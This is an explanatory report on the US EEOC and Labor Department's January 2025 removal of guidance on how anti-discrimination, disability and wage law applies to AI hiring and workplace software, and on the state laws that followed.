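# The removal of US federal guidance on AI discrimination in January 2025

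## What the guidance said: discrimination law and hiring software, 2021 to 2024

In late January 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and Department of Labor took down web pages that explained how existing anti-discrimination law applies to artificial intelligence in hiring and at work. The pages dated from 2022 to 2024, and none of them had made new law. Days before the removal, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, and told agencies to review what they had done under it.

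### Title VII, the ADA and disparate impact

The EEOC enforces the main federal laws against job discrimination. Up to five commissioners run it, and the president names one of them chair. Two of these laws matter most here. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), from 1990, bans disability discrimination and requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, which are changes to their usual practices that let a disabled person apply for a job or do it. Both laws predate chatbot interviews, and neither contains an exemption for software.

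Under Title VII, discrimination can be intentional (disparate treatment), as when an employer sets its software to reject women. Disparate impact requires no intent. It occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group and the employer cannot justify the practice. Most of the worry about hiring software concerns disparate impact, because a tool that learns from a company's past hires can reproduce an old pattern without anyone intending it.

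The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a power company that demanded a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that people could do well without either. In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to prove. Congress answered with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the doctrine into Title VII along with who has to prove what. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), the agency's document on hiring software and Title VII, sets the test out as three questions. One of its examples, an employer that makes every applicant pass a physical agility test, is enough to show how they work:

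1. The women whom the employer rejected must show that the test screens out women disproportionately.
2. If they do, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That means tying it to the skills this particular job takes, not to fitness in general.
3. If the employer manages that, the women can still win by pointing to another test that would predict performance about as well and exclude fewer of them, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

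### What technical assistance is

The EEOC launched an initiative on AI and "algorithmic fairness" in October 2021, according to *U.S. Agencies Release Guidance Documents About ADA Compliance for Employers Using Algorithms* (2022), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. The agency held listening sessions on disability and a public hearing on automated hiring, according to the employment-law blog Workforce Bulletin. It also published two documents it calls technical assistance, one on the ADA in May 2022 and one on Title VII in May 2023.

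EEOC technical assistance ranks below both regulations and formal guidance. Regulations bind employers. The agency proposes them, takes public comments and publishes a final text that courts apply. Congress let the EEOC write such regulations under the ADA, but only procedural ones under Title VII. Formal guidance, which the commissioners adopt by vote, does not bind employers or courts, but it states the Commission's official position. Technical assistance needs only the chair's approval. When the Title VII document appeared, the law firm Littler told its clients that the full Commission does not vote on such documents.

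The EEOC stated on both documents that they lacked the force of law and announced no new policy. So nobody could sue an employer for ignoring the documents, only for breaking Title VII or the ADA. Because a chair could issue such documents without a vote, a later chair could withdraw them the same way. Employers still had good reason to read them, since the agency that investigates discrimination charges was explaining in advance how it understood the law.

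### The May 2023 document on Title VII

The EEOC limited this document to the first question in a disparate-impact case, which is whether a tool has an adverse impact (the agency uses "adverse" and "disparate" interchangeably). The document did not address whether the tool measures anything useful or whether anyone intended to discriminate.

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how to measure adverse impact and how to validate a test, meaning to gather evidence that it measures or predicts something important for the job. The Guidelines apply to any "selection procedure", defined as any measure, or combination of measures, that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. The EEOC concluded that software meets this definition whenever employers use it to "make or inform" decisions about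 hiring, promotion or firing. This covers a score that a recruiter only looks at before choosing, as well as a chatbot that rejects people outright. The agency had in mind résumé scanners that search for keywords, software that rates video interviews by facial expression and speech, and games that produce a "job fit" score.

Employers often buy hiring software from a vendor and know little about how it works. The EEOC said that in many cases employers are still responsible for the results. An employer that administers a discriminatory test may be liable even if someone else developed it, and may also be responsible for the actions of a vendor it has authorized to act on its behalf. The employer could still be liable if the vendor wrongly assured it that the tool had no adverse impact. The agency therefore suggested that employers ask vendors, before signing a contract, whether they had checked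 for lower selection rates in protected groups, and by what standard.

The best-known standard is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines. It divides each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance, by the highest group's rate. A result below 80% suggests adverse impact. In the EEOC's example, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores, and 48 white applicants (60%) and 12 Black applicants (30%) advance. The ratio is 30/60, or 50%, which is below the threshold and so could be evidence of discrimination.

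It could be evidence; it does not settle the matter. Nor does passing the rule clear an employer, and here the EEOC's warning deserves more attention than the rule itself. Suppose that 10,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the software passes 50% of one group and 42% of the other. The ratio is 84%, so the employer passes. Yet a gap of that size could hardly arise by chance. The usual check divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of the random variation one would expect if the software treated both groups alike. With an overall pass rate of 46%, that gives

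z = 0.08 / √(0.46 × 0.54 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 11.3

Courts tend to treat a difference as statistically significant when z reaches two or three. In this made-up case, 800 fewer people from the second group pass, yet the result satisfies the four-fifths rule. With small numbers, the rule can instead flag a difference that could easily be due to chance. If 5 of 10 applicants from one group pass and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 60%, well below the rule's 80% threshold, but z is only about 0.9.

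Hiring software can screen thousands of applicants, so the main concern with the four-fifths rule is its failure in large samples. The EEOC noted that differences too small to violate the rule may still indicate adverse impact where an employer makes many selections, or where its own conduct has discouraged people from applying. It cited *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), in which a federal appeals court declined to apply the rule to the large sample of results from the Boston police department's hair test for drugs. The agency added that it might not accept compliance with the rule as proof that a tool is lawful, and advised employers to ask vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on statistical significance.

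The most distinctive passage covers what an employer should do on finding a problem. Developers usually try out several versions of an algorithm, and some may work about equally well while excluding fewer people from a protected group. This matters for the last step of the disparate-impact test, where the worker has to point to a better alternative. Workers might have struggled to find one for older kinds of test, but with an algorithm, the developer's own records may contain it. The EEOC warned that failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm considered during development may give rise to liability.

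The agency left one difficulty with this advice mostly to a footnote. An employer that changes a tool because of its racial results is taking race into account, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that New Haven committed disparate treatment by throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outscored Black ones. The 1991 Act also forbids adjusting test scores by race. The EEOC answered that employers can generally change a tool while developing it, or change their practice going forward. That is a sensible reading of *Ricci*, where the candidates had already taken the exam. But employers retrain and adjust software continually, and the document gave little guidance on when development ends.

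### The May 2022 document on the ADA

The Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, do not apply to disability discrimination. In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), the EEOC explained that vendors who call a tool "bias-free" have typically compared group averages, and that this comparison does not rule out disability discrimination. Each disability is different, so a person may do badly on a test because of a disability even if other disabled people do well on it.

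The agency described three common ways for an employer's software to break the law.

An employer may fail to provide a reasonable accommodation. For example, if an applicant with limited manual dexterity takes a timed knowledge test that requires a keyboard or trackpad, the test will measure dexterity as well as knowledge. The employer has to offer an accessible version, such as one with spoken answers, or consider a different test, unless this would cause significant difficulty or expense. To request an accommodation, the applicant only has to tell the employer or the test's vendor that a medical condition may make the test hard to take, without mentioning the ADA or using the phrase "reasonable accommodation". If the applicant tells the vendor and the vendor does nothing, the employer is likely responsible, even if it never heard about the request.

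Software may also screen out a disabled person, which is unlawful if that person could do the job, with an accommodation where the law requires one. In the EEOC's clearest example, an employer requires a 90% score on a memory test in the form of a video game. A blind applicant may have an excellent memory but fails because they cannot play the game. Validating the test does not protect the employer, because the game may measure most people's memory accurately without measuring this applicant's.

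Finally, the ADA forbids employers from using a tool to ask questions that are likely to reveal a disability, or to gather information about a person's health, before making a conditional job offer. This applies whether or not the applicant is disabled. The agency gave the example of a personality test that asks whether friends would describe the applicant as "generally optimistic". That question is not disability-related, even though the answer may have some connection with mental illness. But if an applicant with major depression answers no and loses the job because of it, the test may still have screened that person out unlawfully.

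The EEOC gave workers advice of their own, which is unusual in a literature that mostly addresses employers:

- Ask for details of any tool the employer uses, and request an accommodation if it might cause trouble.
- After a poor rating, consider whether a health condition explains it, and ask for a reassessment in another format.
- If that fails, file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 where a state or local discrimination law also covers the employer.

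All of this depends on people knowing that software is judging them. In the agency's example, an employer scores productivity partly by keystrokes per minute. A blind employee who dictates to a computer gets a poor rating, and has no reason to ask for a different measure because nobody has mentioned the keystrokes. The agency recommended telling people which traits a tool measures and how, but it presented this as a "promising practice", not a legal duty. This left a gap in the protection the document described that no technical assistance could have closed.

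The Department of Justice (2022) published companion guidance alongside the EEOC's, covering state and local governments as employers too.

### The December 2024 fact sheet on wearables

On December 19, 2024, a month before the change of administration, the EEOC issued *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws* (2024). It applied the ADA's restrictions on medical examinations to devices that employees wear on the job, such as smart watches and rings, location trackers, and helmets that read electrical activity in the brain. An employer that makes an employee wear a watch that records vital signs and gait may be conducting a medical examination, which the law allows only in limited circumstances, for example when it is job-related and consistent with business necessity for that employee, or as part of a voluntary health program. The employer must also store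 the data separately and keep it confidential.

Some uses of data are illegal even if the employer collected it lawfully. An employer may not infer from heart rate and temperature that an employee is pregnant and then fire her. It may not punish dark-skinned workers based on a sensor that reads dark skin less accurately. In another example, an employer tracks an employee who is taking a parent to a dialysis center during lunch, and then asks about the visit. The answer is family medical history, which federal law treats as genetic information. Employers may also have to excuse people from wearing a device, or offer an alternative, because of religion, pregnancy or disability. Charlotte Burrows, then the chair, summed up the agency's position in the press release, EEOC (2024): "There is no high-tech exemption to the nation's civil rights laws."

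### The Labor Department's documents

The EEOC published its documents in 2022 and 2023, before Executive Order 14110. The Labor Department wrote its own because the order required it to.

In a bulletin of April 29, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace*, Looman (2024) instructed the field staff of the Wage and Hour Division, which Jessica Looman then headed, on how pay and leave law applies to software that manages people. Most of the bulletin is not about discrimination. Employers owe wages for all the time they require or allow someone to work, and the number of keystrokes or mouse clicks does not determine what counts as work. Looman's examples are ordinary and convincing. A timekeeping program deducts half an hour for lunch on a day when the employee skipped lunch. A location tracker starts recording time when a construction worker reaches the site, leaving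 out the earlier trip to collect tools at headquarters. A hotel housekeeper who must stay close by until the system assigns the next room is working while waiting.

Software that changes pay rates through the day complicates overtime pay, which is based on a worker's average hourly pay for the week. An employee who earns $1,000 over 50 hours has a regular rate of $20, and the employer owes an extra half of that rate, $10, for each of the 10 hours beyond 40, or $100 more. Looman also warned against leave software that rechecks a worker's eligibility too often or requires more medical detail than the law allows, productivity scores that penalize breaks to pump breast milk, and systems that predict which workers will file complaints. Tools that purportedly detect lying from the voice or face may come under a 1988 law that bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Looman repeatedly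 warned that a program that misapplies the leave rules can harm the whole workforce, while a manager who makes the same error harms a few people.

The same month, the department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which audits companies that hold government contracts, published a guide on discrimination. OFCCP's authority over race and sex discrimination came from a 1965 presidential order, not a statute, so a later president could end it. *Artificial Intelligence and Equal Employment Opportunity for Federal Contractors* (2024) went further than the EEOC had. If an AI tool had an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnicity, the contractor had to validate it under the Uniform Guidelines. OFCCP expected a clear business need, an analysis of job-relatedness, routine independent checks for bias, and a search for less discriminatory alternatives. Contractors had to keep records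 of résumé searches, including the search criteria, and could not pass their obligations on to a vendor. The guide also listed "promising practices", such as telling applicants in advance about AI and never letting it decide alone, which OFCCP acknowledged the law did not expressly require.

OFCCP's *The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs Releases New Guidance*, which announced the guide, also reported that the office had signed a joint statement in which federal agencies promised to enforce existing civil rights, competition and consumer protection law against automated systems. Four agencies, including the EEOC, had made a similar declaration in April 2023. The joint statement created no duties for employers. According to the same announcement, OFCCP had also rewritten the letter with which it opens an audit. The letter now asked for documentation of any AI or other technology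 that a company used to recruit, screen or hire, and this change probably mattered more to contractors than the joint statement did.

The Department of Labor's last document, *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, set out eight principles, to which the department added detailed best practices in October 2024. The department recommended that developers and employers audit AI systems for disparate impact before using them and publish the results. It also recommended that employers explain in plain language what part AI played in a significant decision, give workers a way to appeal to a human, and bargain in good faith with unions over AI and electronic monitoring. It suggested that employers consider sharing productivity gains through higher pay or shorter hours. Some of this restated existing law, but much of it was policy that the Biden administration favored and Congress had never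 enacted. The department called the document non-binding and told employers that they could commit to the principles without adopting any of the practices.

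## January 2025: the executive orders and the documents taken down

The day after the November 2024 election, Trump announced he would repeal Executive Order 14110. On January 13, 2025, a week before the inauguration, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), a civil-liberties group, published copies of more than 250 federal documents on AI, privacy and surveillance because it doubted they would stay online. The collection includes almost everything the EEOC and the Labor Department had written about AI at work, so it is a good record of what the public could read just before the administration changed.

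### Three executive orders in four days

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, his first day in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which canceled more than 70 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order takes up one line of the text printed in the Federal Register (2025). A later clause required the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. This clause called for a White House review of the AI documents three days before Trump issued the order that law firms usually cite as the cause of the removals.

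On January 21, Trump signed Executive Order 14173, which was aimed at diversity programs, not AI. But it revoked the 1965 order that was the basis for the duties in the Labor Department's guide for federal contractors.

Executive Order 14179 followed on Thursday, January 23. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to use its official title, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Its opening section announces that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but the rest of the text revokes nothing. The law firm Mintz noticed this too, writing in *Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2025) that the order does not identify any specific policy that it revokes. It sets up a review instead:

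1. Three White House officials (the science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser) immediately review, with the relevant agency heads, all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions taken pursuant to" Order 14110.
2. They identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy.
3. The agency heads then "suspend, revise, or rescind such actions", or propose to, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

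The words "taken pursuant to" limit the clause to what agencies did because of Biden's order. Trump's order does not mention the EEOC, hiring or web pages, and the only documents it names for revision are two budget-office memoranda on how the federal government itself buys and uses AI.

### The Labor Department's withdrawal

The Labor Department acted before the EEOC did. *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025), published by the legal news service Law360 on Tuesday, January 28, reported that the department had withdrawn its best practices on AI and worker well-being "last week", and that the move followed the order of Thursday, January 23. That would date the withdrawal to January 23 or 24, or possibly the weekend.

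Mintz, however, told its clients on February 12 that the same document was still available. The firm had seen only a notice on the press release, warning that "as of 01/20/2025" some news releases might be out of date. That is the date of the inauguration, and we can't use it to determine when anyone took a page down.

Both reports can be right, because the Department of Labor had published the text both as a web page and as a PDF. On January 31 another law firm, K&L Gates, reported in *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025) that the department had marked the document as possibly outdated, and that it was missing from some of the places where readers used to find it. The same had happened to a guide to inclusive hiring with AI that the department had endorsed in 2024. By February 21 the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* listed the best practices as removed.

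The withdrawal most likely began after Order 14179 and took up to four weeks to complete. The evidence that it began after the order comes from a single reporter's account. The timing matters little legally, since the January 20 order had already called for a review of the same documents.

### January 27 at the EEOC

*EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website* (Cullen, 2025) reported on the evening of Monday, January 27, that the EEOC had taken down many pages, including its material on AI, its resources on protections for LGBTQ workers, and a report on unequal opportunity. Cullen's longer article the next day confirmed that the agency had removed the 2022 document on the ADA, the 2023 document on Title VII, and the landing page that linked to them. The agency did not announce the removals. *EEOC Retires Guidance Protecting LGBTQ Workers and Others From Discrimination*, by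 the law firm Foley & Lardner, described them as silent.

Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's report on the agency's lawsuits, places the EEOC's removal of its AI documents after an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact enforcement. This cannot be right, because Cooley had listed the same three documents as missing in February. The error makes the removal look like a consequence of the campaign against disparate impact, although the EEOC had already given another reason.

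Trump also fired two Democratic EEOC commissioners that Monday, Charlotte Burrows and Jocelyn Samuels, before their terms expired. Burrows had chaired the agency under Biden and once called some AI hiring tools "snake oil", according to TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts*. Foley & Lardner reported that the president had also dismissed the agency's general counsel.

The EEOC needs three commissioners for a quorum, without which it cannot vote. Before the firings it had three Democrats, one vacant seat, and Andrea Lucas, the Republican whom Trump had made acting chair. Afterward only Lucas and one Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal, remained. Day-to-day work continued. The law firm Littler explained in *EEOC Acting Chair Issues Statement on Gender Identity* that the commissioners had unanimously agreed in December 2024 to let senior career staff run routine operations if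 the agency lost its quorum, so staff could still accept and investigate charges.

### What an acting chair can remove alone

Lucas did not need a quorum to take down the AI documents, because technical assistance requires no vote.

Lucas needed a majority of the commissioners to rescind or modify documents they had adopted by vote. In a statement on January 28, she listed what she had done to reverse the previous administration's policies on gender identity. According to Littler, she also named three documents that she opposed but could not rescind or modify alone: the 2024 guidance on workplace harassment, the agency's strategic plan, and its Strategic Enforcement Plan for 2024 to 2028. All three had passed by 3 votes to 2. The statement was not about AI, but the same rule explains what happened to the AI documents.

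The EEOC's Strategic Enforcement Plan lists job discrimination involving technology, including AI and machine learning, among the agency's priorities. Cooley noted that the plan would stay in effect until a quorum changed it. From late January 2025, therefore, the EEOC was officially committed to pursuing discrimination by hiring software, but it offered employers no document on what the law required of that software.

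The firings of Burrows and Samuels left the commission without a quorum, so Lucas still could not undo the plan. Had they stayed, she would presumably have lost a vote three to one. The quorum returned in October 2025, and the harassment guidance came to a vote in 2026.

After the EEOC began to drop lawsuits it had filed on behalf of transgender workers, Samuels told Bloomberg Government that using withdrawals as a "backdoor approach" to rescinding the harassment guidance would be an improper use of the chair's authority (*Trump's Return Upends EEOC's Enforcement Agenda at Record Speed*, 2025). This objection is much weaker for the removal of the AI pages, because the commissioners had never voted on them.

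### Which documents went, and which stayed

*The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the landing page and the documents on Title VII and the ADA were still missing from the EEOC's website on March 21, 2026, almost 14 months after the removal. The Internet Archive's last copy of the landing page with its full content dates from December 23, 2024.

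One page, titled "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA", remained online. It still offered a video, but its links to the ADA document, the tips for workers and the AI initiative all led to error messages. The agency seems to have overlooked the page rather than chosen to keep it. The EEOC had also left up its general fact sheet on employment tests, which explains the Uniform Guidelines but doesn't discuss AI.

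The latest check on the wearables fact sheet and the contractor guide is from March 18, 2025, when Felsberg and Lazzarotti (2025) said on *We Get AI for Work*, a law firm's podcast, that the AI content was gone from the EEOC, OFCCP and Labor Department sites. The Labor Department still has a page called *Artificial Intelligence*, which in May 2026 contained a compliance plan, a strategy and an inventory of AI uses, but nothing for employers.

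In the table, "by" gives the date of the first report that a document had gone.

| Agency | Document | Issued | Removed | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC | *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* | May 2022 | January 27, 2025 | Missing, March 2026 |
| EEOC | Tips for workers on AI and the ADA | May 2022 | By February 21, 2025 | Missing, March 2026 |
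| EEOC | Landing page of the AI and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative | Online by June 2022 | By January 28, 2025 | Missing, March 2026 |
| EEOC | *Select Issues* (Title VII) | May 2023 | January 27, 2025 | Missing, March 2026 |
| EEOC | Fact sheet on wearables | December 2024 | By February 21, 2025 | Missing, March 2025 |
| EEOC | "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" (web page) | Undated | Not removed | Online with broken links, March 2026 |
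| EEOC | Strategic Enforcement Plan, 2024 to 2028 | 2023 | Not removed | Online, March 2026 |
| Labor | *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* | Best practices: October 2024 | From about January 23–24, 2025; complete by February 21 | Not on the department's AI page, May 2026 |
| Labor (Wage and Hour Division) | Bulletin on AI and pay and leave law | April 2024 | By February 21, 2025 | Missing, February 2025 |
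| Labor (OFCCP) | Guide for federal contractors | April 2024 | Between January 31 and February 12, 2025 | Missing, March 2025 |
| Nine agencies | Joint statement on automated systems | April 2024 | Not removed from the Justice Department's site | Online, September 2026 |

It is much less clear when guidance outside employment was removed. The ACLU of Massachusetts had saved copies of the housing department's guidance on AI in advertising and the Education Department's guidance on AI and discrimination in schools. By March 2026, the Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights group, had included both in *Federal Guidelines and Protections You Need to Know About*, a list of guidance that the administration had withdrawn or taken offline. The list does not include dates.

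### The EEOC's explanation, and how well it fits

The EEOC explained the removals only when reporters asked. In February 2025 its spokesperson, Victor Chen, confirmed to Bloomberg that the agency had removed some AI documents while it reviewed them in line with Trump's order. The agency told TechTarget that it had acted because Trump had rescinded Biden's orders on AI, and that it wanted to make sure the documents were consistent with Order 14179.

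Under the order, officials first conduct a review, and agencies then suspend whatever it identifies. The EEOC reversed these steps. It took its pages down two working days after Trump signed the order and was still reviewing them in late February.

There is a bigger problem with the explanation, which is that most of the EEOC's documents had nothing to do with Order 14110. The order's text, in the Federal Register (2023), shows what Biden had asked for. Three of its instructions to the secretary of labor match the three Labor Department documents:

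- Section 6(b)(i) required principles and best practices for employers, to limit AI's harm to workers and increase its benefits. The department's best practices describe themselves as "responsive to" the order.
- Section 6(b)(iii) required guidance that employers who use AI to monitor or augment work must still pay for all hours worked. National Law Review's *Understanding the DOL's Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2024-1* describes the April 2024 bulletin as a response to the order.
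- Section 7.3(a) required guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination in hiring with AI, within a year. OFCCP published its guide after six months.

The order's sections on workers and civil rights did not direct the EEOC to publish anything. The order did direct the Justice Department to call a meeting of federal civil rights offices on algorithmic discrimination, and it encouraged independent agencies to clarify how existing rules apply to AI. But the EEOC had issued its ADA document 17 months before Biden signed the order and its Title VII document five months before, so neither could have been an action taken "pursuant to" the order.

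The wearables fact sheet is less clear-cut, because the EEOC published it in December 2024, while Biden's AI order was in force. The order's general encouragement to clarify existing rules is at most a weak link between the two. The fact sheet is mostly about medical examinations and confidential health data, and the EEOC could have written all of it without the order.

None of this makes the removal unlawful. A chair can withdraw technical assistance at will, without an executive order, and may well decide that an older document conflicts with a new president's policy. The orders gave Lucas a reason to use authority she already had. Monday's other removals support this. The pages on LGBTQ workers came down at the same time, and no order on AI could explain that. Littler connects their removal with a separate order on sex and gender.

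The explanation also does not fit well with what stayed online. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which nine agencies issued, appeared about five months after Order 14110 and mentions a meeting that the order had required. If the review covered anything outside the Labor Department, one would expect it to cover this statement. Yet the Justice Department still had a copy online in September 2026, perhaps because nobody remembered it. The copy includes a paragraph that describes the EEOC's documents on the ADA and Title VII.

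### The contractor guide's second problem

K&L Gates found the guide for federal contractors still online on January 31, but Mintz reported on February 12 that it had apparently disappeared. The guide stayed online longer than the EEOC's documents, although Order 14110 had required the guide but not those documents.

By then the guide had lost the support of both Biden's AI order and President Johnson's Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order behind OFCCP's authority. The 1965 order barred contractors from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or national origin, and required them to take affirmative action, according to *The Executive Order 11246 Grace Period Ends Today, April 21* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025). Trump's order of January 21 (Federal Register, 2025) revoked it and said that contractors "may continue to comply" with the old rules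 for 90 days, which allowed compliance but did not require it. The acting secretary of labor responded with an order to OFCCP, according to *Rescission of Executive Order 11246* (Congressional Research Service).

Either revocation could explain why the guide disappeared, but the loss of Order 11246 is the stronger explanation. Mintz and Cooley both discuss the guide alongside the other AI documents, which is natural in articles about AI policy. But most of the guide told contractors how to meet obligations on race and sex that OFCCP could no longer enforce, so the department would have had to withdraw or rewrite it even if Trump had left Biden's AI order in place. Contractors remained subject to Title VII, but the EEOC, not OFCCP, enforces it. The loss of Order 11246 also makes the guide's removal harder to reverse than the EEOC's removals. A future EEOC chair could quickly put that agency's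 documents back online, but the contractor guide would make little sense until a president restored the 1965 order or Congress replaced it.

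## Reactions in 2025, and the turn to states and courts

The critics and lawyers whom reporters contacted in early 2025 broadly agreed that the removal had not changed any law, but they disagreed about how much cause for concern remained.

### The arguments of early 2025

The administration objected to Biden's AI policy as a whole. In Law360 on January 28, Cullen quoted its complaint of "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI. The EEOC explained the removal to TechTarget by citing the president's orders, not any mistake in its documents. AI was not among the enforcement priorities that National Law Review attributed to Andrea Lucas, the agency's head, in March 2026.

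Olga Akselrod, who works on algorithmic discrimination at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Law360 that the EEOC's documents had given employers "critical information" and reminded workers of their rights. Akselrod expected the removal to increase both legal risk for employers and harm to workers. The ACLU (2023) had welcomed the Title VII document on the day the EEOC released it.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, thought businesses might be as nervous as civil-rights advocates. Scherer, who used to represent employers, said companies look to informal guidance when they write their policies, especially on questions courts have not yet addressed, and "aren't used to experiencing whiplash like this between administrations."

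Lawyers who still represented employers were calmer. Joseph Lockinger of Cooley regretted the loss of "multiple years of work", but pointed out that the agencies had largely told employers that existing law applied to AI tools. David Walton of Fisher Phillips said companies should be building their own guardrails anyway: "Biden's EO didn't change that, and Trump's EO didn't change that." Adam Forman of Epstein Becker Green advised employers to keep consulting the withdrawn documents to comply with current law and prepare for the state laws he expected.

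Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis who had testified before the EEOC on AI in 2023, agreed that the documents had not changed the law. She thought their removal mattered because it was part of "a larger sea change in the priorities of the federal government", away from enforcing civil rights and scrutinizing the technology industry.

### How much was lost

The employers' lawyers were right about liability, and Section 713(b), a little-known part of Title VII, strengthens their case. It protects an employer that relied in good faith on a "written interpretation or opinion of the Commission". If the 2023 document had counted as one, employers that followed it would have had a defense in court, and its withdrawal would have been a real loss to them.

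It did not count. The EEOC's regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, limits the defense to a short list:

- an opinion letter that the Commission has approved, or that its general counsel has issued on its behalf in litigation;
- material that the Commission publishes in the Federal Register and specifically designates as an interpretation of this kind;
- certain findings that a charge has no reasonable cause, if they contain a statement to that effect.

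The EEOC explains on its website that the commissioners vote on formal opinion letters. Its guidelines on affirmative action, also on FindLaw, are an example of the second route, because the agency wrote in them that they are a "written interpretation and opinion" under section 713. Technical assistance, which a chair approves alone, meets none of these conditions. Showing a court that it had followed the 2023 document might help an employer persuade a judge that it had acted reasonably, but following the document never gave employers immunity from liability.

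Employers did lose an official view on questions that the courts had not settled, a loss that Lockinger's summary slightly understates. Anyone could have worked out that Title VII covers software, but it was much less obvious that an employer might be liable for passing over a less discriminatory version of an algorithm, as the EEOC had warned in 2023. Employers with lawyers could still find that warning. In June 2026, Sellers (2026) still told personnel managers in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the EEOC holds employers responsible for vetting their vendors' tools.

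Workers are worse placed than employers, because they lost the EEOC's page of tips for workers and few job applicants have a law firm that sends them updates. So Akselrod's objection applies more strongly to workers than to employers.

The removal interrupted little enforcement because there had been little to interrupt. TechTarget noted that the EEOC had taken no major action over bias in AI hiring tools. The EEOC's best-known case over hiring software was against iTutorGroup, a company that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants. The company settled in August 2023 for $365,000. The alleged discrimination was intentional and used fixed age cutoffs, which the Age Discrimination in Employment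 Act (ADEA), the federal law that protects workers aged 40 and over, plainly forbids. Because it could be identified without the four-fifths rule, the case did not show employers how the agency would handle a tool that had learned its bias from past hires.

### The states step in, up to a point

Walton and Forman predicted that states would fill the gap, and at first sight they were right. Less than two months into 2025, Husch Blackwell, another firm that advises employers, had counted 27 state bills on AI in employment (*AI and Workplace Discrimination*). By late 2026, five states had enacted rules that affect hiring software, but their standards were quite different.

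| State | Rule | In force | What makes an employer liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Regulations under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act | October 1, 2025 | Disparate treatment or disparate impact |
| Illinois | HB 3773 | January 1, 2026 | Use of AI that has a discriminatory effect |
| Texas | HB 149 | January 1, 2026 | Intentional discrimination only |
| Colorado | SB 24-205, replaced by SB 26-189 | The 2024 act never took effect | Under the 2024 act, failure to take reasonable care |
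| Connecticut | SB 5 | October 1, 2026, in part | Existing state discrimination law; using AI is no defense |

Most of these state measures were under way before the federal retreat. Colorado's governor signed the original act in May 2024 and the Illinois governor signed HB 3773 that August, while Biden was president and the EEOC's pages were online. California's regulators were already close to finishing their rules in January 2025, according to Cullen. Only Texas and Connecticut could have been reacting to the retreat, and Texas adopted a standard narrower than the federal one.

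California's regulations come closest to the removed EEOC documents. National Law Review reports that they treat vendors as employers' agents, make an employer's testing for bias relevant evidence in a discrimination case, and require employers to keep records for four years. Illinois requires employers to give notice when they use AI and bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. People can bring complaints under the law themselves.

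Texas, by contrast, does not accept unequal results alone as proof of intent, as National Law Review points out. An employer whose software rejects far more Black than white applicants would be liable under the Texas AI act only if someone proved intent to discriminate. The applicants could still sue under Title VII, a federal law, but the state would not fill any gap that federal agencies left.

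Colorado fits the prediction least well. Its 2024 act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with risk programs, impact assessments and notices to applicants. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, but on May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Mills attributes the "reasonable care" standard to Colorado without distinguishing the two acts, so it is safer to attribute it only to the 2024 act, which never took effect.

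In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so to get rid of one the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to override it.

Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026. Since October, employers there can no longer defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that software made the decision. Mills calls this the strictest provision on employer liability in any state. That seems too strong, because the EEOC told employers in 2022 and 2023 that buying a tool from a vendor would not excuse them, and it cited no new law for this. Connecticut's larger change may be the notices that employers must start giving in October 2027, since applicants who don't know that software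 scored them can't do much with a rule about defenses. The notices must cover a tool's purpose, its trade name and the data it uses.

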